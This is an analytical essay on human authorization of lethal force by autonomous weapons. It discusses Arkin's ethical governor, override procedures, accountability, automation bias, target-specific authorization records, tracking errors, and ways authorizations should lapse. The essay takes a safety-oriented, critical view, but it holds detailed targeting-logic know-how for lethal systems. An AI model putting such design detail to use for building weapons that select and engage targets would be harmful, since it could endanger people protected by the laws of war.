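Arkin and colleagues contrast their approach with Klein's three arrangements for armed unmanned vehicles. In a "kill box" operation, people designate an area where the vehicle may release its weapons once it has identified a target and obtained authority to fire. The other two are the clear-to-fire message on arrival and command by negation. The arrangements differ most in what an operator's silence means:

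| Arrangement | What people decide | If the operator stays silent during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Where the vehicle may fire, and whether to release its weapons | It holds fire until it has release authority |
| Clear to fire on arrival | Which target to attack, and when to clear the shot | It holds fire |
| Command by negation | Whether to veto a shot | It may fire |
| Arkin's governor | Which kinds of target to attack and where, before launch | It may fire if an obligation applies and nothing forbids the shot |

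Arkin's group puts the kill box and the target descriptions into the robot's constraints ahead of time. The robot then confirms each target itself, and its software sets permission-to-fire during the mission, so nobody has to send a message when the robot arrives.

This makes the design less cautious than "prohibited by default" suggests. The robot needs a human's authorization for a kind of target, but once the operator has accepted that obligation, the robot can take every shot that fits it without waiting for further approval. During the mission, the operator can veto a shot, just as an overseer can under command by negation.

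Militaries sometimes choose a stricter arrangement than their equipment requires. The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator decides whether to attack each target, which is much closer to clear-to-fire. This is a policy, so a commander could drop it without changing the drone.

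### Two keys to fire, one to stop

An operator who wants the robot to fire when the governor refuses needs a second person. Arkin and colleagues adapt this requirement from a safety rule for unmanned weapons. Two authorized people must each send a separate message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the platform that launched the robot.

The software would first list the prohibitions that the shot would violate and warn the operator if no obligation calls for the shot. The operator would have to acknowledge each violation. If the override went ahead, the software would notify military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues consider the robot no longer autonomous at that point. They regard it as an extension of the soldiers using it, who take on full responsibility.

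Stopping the robot takes only one operator. The override formula is flawed, but it is right to make stopping easier than overriding. A mistaken stop may let a truck escape, while a mistaken override may kill people whom the laws of war protect.

Requiring a second person to authorize force helps only if that person might refuse. Arkin and colleagues suggest the operator's immediate superior, who may have wanted to use force in the first place. A military lawyer outside the unit would be a better check but would take longer.

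### A test with one experimenter

Arkin and colleagues ran what they call a feasibility experiment to test whether the advisor would display all the relevant obligations and prohibitions. One of the experimenters posed as a naive user, logged on and tried to start two missions.

The first mission involved Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor showed the user that the mission obliged them to fire on the targets but prohibited firing near cultural property. The second came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man. For a similar mission with an unmanned aircraft, the advisor displayed the user's obligations toward prisoners and under the laws of war.

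The software showed the right text, but the test had no real users and no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether reading the text would have improved anybody's decision. Arkin and colleagues say they were continuing with experiments on whether advised users comply with the rules more often than unadvised ones.

The Apache case also shows how the two-key procedure could fail. Someone instructed the pilot to kill the wounded man. If that person was the pilot's superior, two people who had already agreed to the killing would have held both keys. The second key would then have added no further check, though the warnings and the report to outside lawyers might still have deterred them.

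### Can a signature settle who is responsible?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death, and that with fully autonomous weapons there is no such person. The programmers can say that they warned the army about the machine's limits and could not predict its choices. The commanding officer did not control those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commander's control but not autonomous enough to take the blame.

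Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot can have built-in rules, and that people can explicitly accept responsibility for those rules at every stage. They add that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that most people don't consider them unethical. They also admit it would be "naïve" to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

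The reply is convincing for mistakes in the orders. Suppose an operator accepts an obligation to attack every vehicle in a valley, and the robot destroys a school bus. The operator could have read the order, foreseen what it might lead to, and refused. Sparrow's argument also does not quite apply to this robot, because it concerns machines whose choices nobody can predict, while the governor tests conditions that people wrote down.

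The reply is much weaker for mistakes in perception. Suppose the order covers only enemy convoys, and the software classifies three farm trucks as one. The operator accepted an order to attack convoys without accepting how the robot recognizes them. Arkin and colleagues keep machine learning that nobody can inspect out of the governor's ethical components, but the governor gets its facts from perception software, which engineers today would normally train on examples. No one can read software trained this way as an operator reads a list of obligations.

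A similar problem arises when the target changes. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts down individual tanks and breaks the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible.

One could answer that people often accept liability for things they can't control. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the damage it does, however careful they were. A state could accept responsibility for compensating its robots' victims in the same way. Criminal punishment is different because most war crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, require intent and knowledge. An operator who honestly believed that the robot would attack only convoys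 had neither, even if they typed their name on a screen to authorize the use of force.

Consent also makes blame fair only if it is reasonably free. The operator may be a junior soldier whose commander told them to fly the mission. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A checkbox could put the operator in that position and protect the people who bought, trained and approved the robot.

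*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army colonel's paper for the Army War College, stresses the commander's responsibility, but its standard of meaningful human control also includes awareness of the situation, a system people can interpret, and the ability to intervene. The advisor mainly provides clear accountability, which is only part of Bell's standard. A more defensible version would also show the operator how often the classifier is wrong, for example that it mistook farm vehicles for army trucks in one test out of 50. An operator who accepted that figure would at least have knowingly taken a risk.

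### Do people read what they approve?

Even for orders, Arkin's reply assumes that operators think before they accept. There is good reason to doubt that they always would.

Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations can sometimes strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. This is a problem for the advisor, whose remedy is to show the operator more explanation. Most of the research comes from fields such as medicine and public administration, so it is only indirect evidence about soldiers.

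*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) studied volunteers in a simulated drone mission. They had to remember whether briefly displayed targets were enemies or civilians and then decide whether to fire. A robot gave randomly generated opinions. When it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, had helped to design the responsibility advisor 15 years earlier. The volunteers were not trained operators, and the images were deliberately hard to remember, so the size of the effect might differ in real operations.

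Training may reduce automation bias, but a little training could increase it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with no knowledge of AI tended to distrust the system slightly, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The advisor checks when the operator last trained, which doesn't show how much the operator knows about AI.

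The Patriot crews in 2003 were trained soldiers with lives at stake. The US Defense Science Board concluded in a 2005 review that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had taught its operators to trust the software.

Human approval can also become routine. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied relying on the program in this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval of those targets was a very weak check.

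Checklists may still be useful. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when hospitals across Ontario adopted similar checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. One plausible explanation is that surgical teams in the eight pilot hospitals used the list to talk to each other, while some in Ontario just filled it in. Typing a name before each mission could likewise prompt people to deliberate or become a formality.

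An army could plant faulty orders in training to test whether operators scrutinize missions before accepting them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The advisor could occasionally offer a mission with an obligation that no competent operator should accept, such as an order to attack every vehicle near a market. If most operators accepted it, requiring their signatures on real missions would give the army someone to blame without making the missions any safer.

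## How can an authorization for a particular target be written for a machine?

To keep shells from reaching the artillery battery, a commander may want one particular truck destroyed and every other truck left alone. The 2009 prototype could not express this. The obligation behind its convoy strike was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which applies to any enemy convoy. The prototype's constraint record has no field for a particular target, an issuing officer or a period of validity.

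The prototype tests conditions built from whole statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is within a kill zone". This is propositional logic, which has no names for individual things. For a condition to single out a particular truck, the software needs a way to refer to that truck and a way to check that the vehicle on camera is the same one.

### Class, place, behaviour and individual

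An authorization can pick out its targets in four ways, and each requires the machine to recognize something different:

| Scope | Example | What the machine must recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Class | "You may attack enemy tanks" | What type of object it is, and whose |
| Place | "You may attack enemy vehicles at the river crossing" | Where the target is |
| Behaviour | "You may fire on anyone who is shooting at the checkpoint" | What happened, and who did it |
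| Individual | "You may attack the truck that left the depot at 06:10" | That this is the same truck |

Some weapons already select targets by class. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) mentions anti-radar and anti-tank systems among weapons that select their own targets within limits that human operators set. A working radar is fairly easy to recognize because it broadcasts a signal. An army truck is harder, since a farmer may own the same model.

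Identifying a target by location works best if the target doesn't move. Coordinates are enough to identify a bridge, but any vehicle might drive across it, so an order to attack vehicles usually has to specify a class of vehicle as well as a place. The machine also has to allow for errors in its measurements. If it locates a truck 30 metres inside the authorized area but could be wrong by 50 metres, the truck may be outside. A cautious rule would permit the shot only if the whole margin of error lay inside the area.

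An authorization based on behaviour can cover people nobody could have listed beforehand. The machine has to detect an event, such as a gunshot, and attribute it to the right person, which is difficult in a crowd. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a language model that helps run a military checkpoint. One bars lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Others require the system to identify unknown vehicles before escalating, to attempt de-escalation before using force, and to only observe and report if noncombatants may be present.

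The rule "Do not fire unless you have confirmed hostile intent" makes confirmation necessary for firing but not sufficient, so it is not an authorization. Similarly, a sign reading "no entry without a ticket" does not entitle a ticket holder to walk in after closing time. Only one of the ten rules mentions authorization, and it concerns pursuing people beyond the checkpoint's perimeter. To meet an authorization requirement, someone would have to add a rule that permits firing, such as "You may fire on a person who is shooting at the checkpoint."

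Weapons can sometimes pick out individual objects too. *Stop Saying "AI"* gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can select specific targets among a group of vessels. This may be easier than it sounds if the target is the only aircraft carrier in the group, because a description of the class is then enough to identify it. Such a description can't identify a particular truck, because trucks are mass-produced.

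### The truck and its track

Suppose the truck leaves an ammunition depot at 06:10. An analyst marks it in the aircraft's video, and the commander authorizes an attack. The aircraft's software represents the truck as a track, which is a running record of sightings that the software attributes to one object. The commander has therefore authorized an attack on a truck that the software stores as track 17.

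The truck drives into a wood, and the aircraft loses sight of it for a minute. When the truck comes out, the software might not recognize it and might open a new record, track 23. An authorization tied to track 17 would then match nothing, so the robot would hold fire. The commander would lose a target, but the robot wouldn't attack the wrong vehicle.

The more dangerous error is transferring the track to another vehicle. Suppose a second army truck was parked in the wood, and it drives out while the first one stops. The software has predicted where the first truck should emerge, finds a truck of the right size there, and attaches the new sightings to track 17. The robot's authorization is now attached to the wrong truck. Its records show no sign of the error, because the track number, vehicle class and road are unchanged.

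These errors accumulate. If the software has a 95% chance of picking the right vehicle each time the truck goes out of sight, its chance of still following the right one after five such gaps is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.)

A program that tracks a target for a weapon should be much quicker to declare the track lost than a program that counts traffic, which can guess which car came out of a tunnel. If the track is lost, the commander only misses a chance to fire. The robot could then look for a distinguishing mark or send a picture to a person who can confirm that it is the same truck. These checks don't help if the analyst marked the wrong truck at the depot.

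### A sample record

The invented record below shows what an authorization for this truck might look like. It permits force against the truck but does not require it. It would also need a start time, an end time and a means of withdrawal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Commander of the 2nd Brigade, with a digital signature |
| Basis in the rules of engagement | Rule 14: brigade commanders may authorize attacks on vehicles that supply enemy artillery |
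| Military purpose | To keep shells from reaching the battery at the quarry |
| Target description | Truck A: an enemy army truck with a torn canvas cover, which left the depot at 06:10 (track 17) |
| Area | The road from the depot to the river bridge |
| Number of engagements | One |
| Required evidence | 95% certainty that it is an enemy army truck, an unbroken track from the depot, and a clear view of the torn cover |

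An authorization should name both its issuer and the rule it is based on. The software can then check the signature against a list of officers and their powers, and reject a captain's authorization under Rule 14 if that rule gives the power only to brigade commanders.

Software cannot test whether the stated purpose is true or whether destroying the truck would serve it, so the entry is written for people. The commander must state in it why this attack is militarily necessary, rather than leaving others to infer this from the existence of an order. A reviewing lawyer could send back an entry such as "to weaken the enemy", which would fit any target.

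The record should define "one engagement", because the term could mean one missile or one target. If the first missile misses, a robot programmed to count missiles will stop, but one programmed to count targets can fire again. The software also has to keep count. The limit matters even more when the authorization covers a class of targets, because a robot meant to attack up to three trucks could otherwise attack thirty.

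Suppose that truck B, the same model and color, is driving 200 feet behind truck A. It joined the road from a side street, and the software has assigned it track 18.

| Condition | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy army truck, with 95% certainty | Yes | Yes |
| On the road from the depot to the bridge | Yes | Yes |
| Track 17, unbroken from the depot | Yes | No |
| Torn canvas cover | Yes | No |
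| Result | May fire | May not fire |

The law does not protect truck B, which may be carrying more shells than truck A. The robot holds fire only because nobody has authorized an attack on it. If the order had read "You may attack enemy army trucks on this road", the robot could have fired on both.

The record requires the torn cover as well as the track because the tracking software can make an error without detecting it. If it transferred track 17 to truck B, truck B would pass every test except the cover. But on a dusty road the camera may not show either cover clearly, and the robot then has to hold fire on truck A too.

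### Tying the authorization to the target

Even when the records are careful, the software must combine them correctly. Arkin's formula requires at least one true obligation, but that obligation need not be about the target of the shot.

Suppose trucks A and B are both on the depot road, and an obligation is true whenever truck A is there. If the controller proposes firing at truck B, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation is true. The formula therefore permits the shot at truck B because of an order about truck A.

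The prototype's statements refer only to "the target", without a name. If evidence about two possible targets were in the shared store together, the software could combine "the target is a convoy", from a convoy outside the kill zone, with "the target is within a kill zone", from a lone truck inside it. An order to attack convoys in the kill zone would then appear to apply, although there was no convoy in the zone. The prototype probably avoided this error in its demonstrations, because each one involved a single enemy target and the software recomputed its evidence for every proposed action.

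The remedy is to make the target part of the condition. Let x be the object the robot proposes to attack, s the situation, F the set of prohibitions and A the set of authorizations:

MayFire(x, s) ⇔ [for every f in F, the shot at x respects f in s] ∧ [for at least one a in A, a covers x in s]

An authorization a covers x in s only if all of these hold:

- a comes from an officer with the power to issue it, and is in force
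- x matches the target description in a
- x is inside the area in a
- the evidence about x meets the standard in a
- the robot has engagements left under a

Every line must refer to the same authorization as well as the same target. Suppose one order lets the robot attack truck A on the depot road, and another lets it attack artillery anywhere in the valley. Software that checked each field separately would find an order covering truck A and an order covering the valley, and might attack truck A ten kilometres from the depot road, which neither order authorizes. The software should check that a single order covers both the target and the place.

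The weapon also has to hit x and nothing else. In the designers' hypothetical figures for the prototype, a Hellfire missile endangers combatants within 10 feet of the impact, and a GBU-12 bomb endangers them within 1,000 feet. A GBU-12 dropped on truck A would probably destroy truck B as well. The limit on collateral damage wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it protects civilians, and truck B belongs to the enemy's army. If the commander wants only truck A destroyed, the record should limit the choice of weapon. If the missile has its own seeker that selects a target in the last seconds of flight, the seeker needs the target description too.

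### Missions as flow graphs

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, with funding from the missile maker Raytheon, have developed a method for writing a whole mission in a form that both a commander and a robot can follow. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe their method in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*.

A planner draws the mission as a graph in which each box is a goal, such as launching the vehicle or finding a boat. Three arrows can lead out of a box, one for each outcome. Success usually leads to the next goal, failure leads to troubleshooting or recovery, and an exception leads to a goal such as holding position and waiting for instructions.

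In one of the report's four example missions, unmanned craft go after pirates who are attacking a merchant ship. The craft launch, search, approach and track the boats, issue a warning, and attack if the pirates persist. The human commander must confirm each contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and must order lethal force before the craft use it, so authorization is a step in the mission. In the report, supervisors can authorize critical steps in real time or in advance. An advance authorization stored in the robot's memory raises the same problems of scope and identity as the truck example.

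The third arrow, the exception, could improve on Arkin's design, in which a robot that finds no obligation to attack continues its mission. In a mission graph, a missing authorization could instead lead to a goal such as "follow the truck and ask". In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) originally let the exception mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot can't determine whether it has succeeded. It needs a more precise meaning, because a commander would want the robot to respond differently to a surrendering crew than to a fogged camera.

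*Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, a Naval Postgraduate School project web page, describes the project's aim as confidence that robots will do what commanders order and won't do what they forbid. This aim doesn't cover a truck that no order mentions. The graph partly fills this gap, since a robot that only pursues the goals in its graph won't attack anything unless the graph contains an attack. But someone must still have specified which boats an attack goal covers.

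### Checking the orders before launch

The group translates each mission into an ontology, a machine-readable description of the things in a mission and the relations between them. Software can query the ontology for missing prerequisites and contradictions. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) explains two of the relations. "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a particular goal, and "canIdentify" means that it can recognize when it is about to violate a particular constraint. The software can use these relations to verify that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to break its constraints.

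A similar relation would be useful for authorizations. If the commander's record depends on recognizing a torn canvas cover, and nobody has listed the aircraft as able to do so, the software could reject the order before takeoff. But if an engineer wrongly records that the camera can recognize a torn cover, the software will accept a mission that the robot can't reliably carry out. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough.

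OWL, the ontology language they use, also treats missing facts as unknown rather than false, which could be dangerous for authorizations. Suppose there is a rule that every attack has an authorizing officer, and somebody leaves the issuer field blank. A person would see an incomplete form, but OWL's reasoning software can infer that some unnamed officer exists and report no error.

OWL also lets different names refer to the same thing. If a rule gives each order exactly one target, and a clerk enters both truck A and truck B as the target of one order, the software may infer that they are the same truck. The designers can prevent this by stating that the two are different. Brutzman and colleagues were also exploring SHACL, a language for checking data against a required form, which can flag a blank field as an error.

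### What the Naval Postgraduate School tested

The group ran two underwater robots, *Phoenix* and *Aries*. For *Aries*, it checked every possible outcome of each mission to prove that the programs worked as intended. Neither vehicle's mission software included ethical constraints.

The evidence for the newer method comes from simulation. By 2020 the researchers had interactively run a simulated rescue of a sailor overboard in two programming languages, and had laid out all four missions in their simulator. They refer to simulated evidence of correctness for all four, but also say that each still needs a full demonstration of the method. They leave automated testing of every branch of every mission to future work, and recommend field experiments.

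The hardest mission is the most relevant to identifying a particular target. In it, an adversary makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, the robots detect the signals and counterattack immediately, which the researchers call a war crime. In the other, the robots check the signals against other evidence of the ship's identity and need a human's authorization before using lethal force, so they don't attack.

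This scenario is a good illustration of why an authorization should require more than one kind of evidence. It is weaker evidence that requiring authorization saves lives, because the safer version adds both better identification and human approval, and the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The scenario also assumes that the same signals don't fool the human.

### Rules that can express a permission

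The prototype's constraints are either prohibitions or obligations, so it has no record type for a permission like the one for truck A. Some recent rule languages do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a language in which a rule can take the form "permitted(e) if cond", where e is an action and cond is a condition. The permission for truck A might begin:

permitted(attack(truck_A)) if on_depot_road(truck_A)

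The target's name appears in both the action and the condition, a binding that Arkin's formula lacks. The language can also state that an action is not permitted, and it keeps authorizations separate from obligations. The 2026 framework would need to change for a weapon, though, because it penalizes plans that break a policy instead of ruling them out. A robot that added up rewards and penalties might choose an unauthorized attack if destroying a convoy were valuable enough.

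*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots, though not laws of war, in a logic with separate operators for permitted, obligatory and forbidden acts. The rules can have exceptions, and whoever writes them can specify which prevails when two conflict. For example, a rule against attacking people who are surrendering could override the permission to attack truck A if the driver got out with his hands up. But a careless rule-writer could rank the two the wrong way round. Arkin's governor is safer in this respect, because an obligation can never override a prohibition.

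The closest recent counterpart to the sample record is a proposal for military mission plans in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). A planner would write an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with rules a machine can apply. Each rule would contain a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. The system would record which officer approved the plan, and the rules could limit a mission's area, period and classes of target. For designated kinds of attack, the robot would also need separate approval from each of several officers.

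Blycha and colleagues also want the system to refuse intelligence whose source it can't verify, which would help with the required-evidence field. But their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They limit targets by class, so a plan that permitted attacks on "enemy army trucks" would cover truck B as well as truck A.

A more expressive language makes the commander's intention easier to write down, but it doesn't help the aircraft tell the trucks apart. The rule can permit an attack on truck A, but the tracking software or a person looking at the picture still has to identify track 17 as truck A.

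## When should an authorization lapse, and how is it kept current?

Even if a commander describes truck A perfectly, the robot can destroy it at the wrong time. If the commander authorizes the attack at 06:15 and the battery at the quarry surrenders at 09:00, the truck still matches the description in the order, but destroying it no longer serves the order's purpose.

Military necessity goes out of date like this because it depends on the campaign as well as on the target. Some changes make an attack unlawful, and others only make it pointless or contrary to what the commander now wants:

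| What changes | Can the robot's sensors detect it? | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The crew gets out and surrenders | Often | The robot may not attack the crew, though the truck is still a military objective |
| The driver is wounded and helpless | Sometimes | The robot may not attack the driver |
| The truck turns off the depot road | Yes | The order no longer covers it |
| Soldiers unload the shells and pick up refugees | Rarely | The harm to civilians would probably be excessive |
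| Another aircraft has already destroyed the truck | Sometimes | There is nothing left to gain, and rescuers may be standing around the wreck |
| The battery surrenders | No | The attack is probably still lawful, but its stated purpose is gone |
| A ceasefire begins | No | The attack would break the ceasefire |

Better cameras would help with most of these rows but not with the last two, where the change happens somewhere else.

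### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same duty applies if the target turns out to have special protection, or if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 41 forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

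Article 57 doesn't specify to whom the change must become apparent. This hardly matters with a human pilot, but with a robot, the commander may have information that the machine lacks, such as a radio report that refugees are now in the truck. Or the camera may record the refugees climbing in while nobody is watching the picture. An army could avoid ever having a duty to cancel by using robots that nobody watches. But article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which is a good argument against doing this.

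The Hague Regulations of 1907 require the authorities to notify their troops of a ceasefire officially and in good time. Fighting stops immediately after the notification or on a date fixed in advance. This works only if the troops receive the notice and believe it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered. His orders had no end date, and he took leaflets announcing the end of the war for enemy tricks. He stopped only when his former commanding officer flew to the island and relieved him of duty in person.

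### What the governor rechecks

Arkin's governor would notice some of the changes in the table, because it refreshes its evidence in every cycle.

The order itself stays in force until somebody changes the field that marks it as active. The prototype gives that field no expiry time, and the procedure does not deactivate an obligation when its purpose no longer exists.

An authorization's expiry may not matter much for an aircraft with a few hours of fuel, since its orders end with the mission, but it matters far more for a robot that guards a border for months.

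In Arkin's design, the checking loop runs only while someone has authorized lethal responses. A programmer could make the authorization lapse by making that condition false whenever the commander's latest confirmation is more than, for instance, ten minutes old. The rest of the procedure could stay as it is.

### Four ways for an authorization to end

An authorization can end at a fixed time, on an event, through a message that revokes it, or because nobody renewed it. Suppose the aircraft loses its radio link at 08:50:

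| Mechanism | Example | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end time | "You may attack truck A until 10:00" | The authorization stands until 10:00 |
| Ending event | "You may attack truck A until the battery surrenders" | It stands unless the robot can detect the surrender itself |
| Revocation | "You may attack truck A until I tell you to stop" | It stands indefinitely |
| Renewal | "You may attack truck A for ten minutes", repeated while the need lasts | It ends by 09:00 |

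A fixed end time requires only a working clock, but the commander has to guess several hours ahead how long the need will last. If the commander guesses 10:00, the robot is still authorized to destroy the truck for an hour after the surrender.

An ending event fits the purpose of the attack much better, but two wordings that mean nearly the same thing to a soldier can have opposite effects on a robot that has received no news. If the order lasts "until the battery surrenders" and the software treats missing statements as false, the robot will infer that the battery has not surrendered and keep its authorization. If the order instead applies "while the battery is still fighting" and the software requires recent evidence of this, the robot will hold fire.

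A commander need not choose just one mechanism. The definition of a valid authorization at the end of the last section required that the authorization be "in force", and the four can supply the test. For an authorization *a* at time *t*, with a renewal period *d*:

InForce(a, t) ⇔ start ≤ t < end ∧ (t − time of last renewal) < d ∧ no revocation received ∧ no ending event detected

Any one of these conditions can end the authorization without help from the others. (An engineer should first replace the governor's reversible override with separate stop and enable signals, because a lapse under the original formula could turn a stop into permission to fire.)

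Obligations are harder to end cleanly than permissions. Broersen and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, formalize a duty to do something before a deadline, which the agent violates if the deadline arrives first. Governatori and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, add that some duties end at the deadline and others survive it. Someone who misses the due date on an electricity bill still has to pay it, but the duty to deliver a wedding cake ends with the wedding.

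"Destroy truck A by 10:00" could mean that the authorization expires at 10:00 or that the task is due by then. At 10:01, one programmer's robot would drop the task, while another's would treat it as overdue and keep hunting for the truck. The deadline also gives the robot a reason to take a poor shot at 09:58. "You may attack truck A until 10:00" avoids both problems because it permits an attack without requiring one.

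### Leases

Computer scientists worked out the logic of renewal for networks in which many computers keep local copies of a central server's files. When somebody changes a file, the existing copies become out of date, and the server may be unable to reach every computer that has one.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that a file server grant each computer a lease, which is the right to use its copy of a file for a limited time. During that time, the server must get the computer's approval before it lets anyone change the file. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. A lost message or a crashed machine therefore delays the change but doesn't leave anyone relying on an old copy. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well because they limited those delays without requiring too many renewals.

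Waiting for an authorization to expire is the part that carries over best to a battlefield. Suppose the commander wants to send medics down the depot road and can't reach the robotic aircraft. If its authorization stands until someone revokes it, the commander can never be sure the road is safe. If the authorization lasts ten minutes, the commander can stop renewing it, wait for it to expire, and then send the medics without having to hear from the aircraft.

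That knowledge depends on the clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer with a slow clock may keep using its copy after the lease has ended, while one with a fast clock only renews too early. A robot should therefore shorten its lease to allow for delays and clock errors. If a message can take 20 seconds to arrive and the clocks can differ by 10 seconds, the robot should treat a ten-minute lease as nine and a half minutes. An engineer should also plan for the robot losing its clock altogether, and the safe choice is to treat every authorization as lapsed.

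### When nobody can reach the robot

Under revocation, a robot that receives no message from the commander keeps its authorization, while under renewal it loses it. The two schemes differ little while the link works. If the battery surrenders at 09:00 and the commander reacts within five minutes, either scheme protects the truck from then on. But if the link fails at 08:50, the commander's cancellation at 09:05 never arrives. Under revocation, the robot could still destroy the truck at 09:20 or at noon, whereas under renewal its authorization would have lapsed at 09:00 for lack of a renewal.

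Web browsers have had the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which its issuer can revoke if someone steals the site's key. For years, many browsers accepted the certificate when they couldn't reach the revocation service, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. One response has been to issue certificates that expire sooner, and the issuer Let's Encrypt now offers some that last about six days.

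The American air force faced a far more serious version of the problem in the late 1950s. Soviet missiles might destroy its nuclear bombers on the ground if they waited for confirmation of a Soviet attack. So on a warning, the bombers could take off and fly toward their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. Crews had to turn back at that point unless they had received an authenticated order to attack. The air force first called this "fail safe" and later "positive control". If the rule had been to attack unless recalled, a broken radio could have started a nuclear war.

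The bomber rule prevented an attack when no order came, but it did much less to prevent one when an order was sent by mistake, and the same limit applies to robots. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, a faulty signal sends American bombers to attack Moscow, and the crews have been trained to ignore voices on the radio telling them to come home. Renewal handles this better than a single go order because a mistaken renewal lasts only ten minutes, though that is still long enough to destroy a truck.

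Britain's instructions to its nuclear submarines are meant to remain in force when communications are lost. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. If those instructions lapsed when contact was lost, an enemy could escape retaliation by striking London first.

This is also the strongest objection to renewal in ordinary war. An enemy who can jam the link can disarm every robot that depends on it. Jamming is one of the main reasons developers in Ukraine have built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, and a drone that had to hear from its commander every few minutes would lose some of that advantage. A commander can reduce the loss by granting longer authorizations for targets that change slowly. For example, if an authorization to attack a truck lasts ten minutes, one for a bunker that has been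 part of a front line for a year can last longer.

### Authority that runs out during an attack

Many computer systems check a user's authority once, when the user opens a file. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model*, argue that systems should often keep checking while the user has access, and end the access when a required condition no longer holds. In their model, use can also change what the user may do next. For example, each minute of a call on a prepaid phone card reduces the credit, and the call ends when the credit runs out.

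Firing uses up the single engagement that truck A's authorization allows. The authorization's other conditions should hold throughout the attack, not just when the controller first proposes it, and the governor's repeated checks partly ensure this.

A computer can close a file at any moment, but a robot can't always take back a shot. Suppose a robot fires a missile that needs 30 seconds to reach a truck, and the authorization has 10 seconds left. The authorization would lapse 20 seconds before impact. The robot should therefore fire only if the authorization will last through the flight, with a margin. If the missile can change course, the robot should also keep checking until impact and steer it into empty ground if the truck's crew surrenders. An unguided bomb can't be redirected, so its authorization should require more recent evidence before release.

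### How long should an authorization last?

The answer depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. Suppose that at the start, the commander is certain that the truck is a proper target, and that this status lasts for two hours on average. Suppose also that it is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it still holds after *t* minutes is then:

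p(t) = e^(−t/120)

This falls to 95% after about six minutes, 78% after 30 minutes, and 50% after 83 minutes.

The result is proportional to the average duration, so it is easy to work out for other targets:

| Average time the status lasts | Confidence reaches 95% after | Confidence reaches 78% after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 74 minutes | 6 hours |
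| 30 days | 37 hours | 7½ days |

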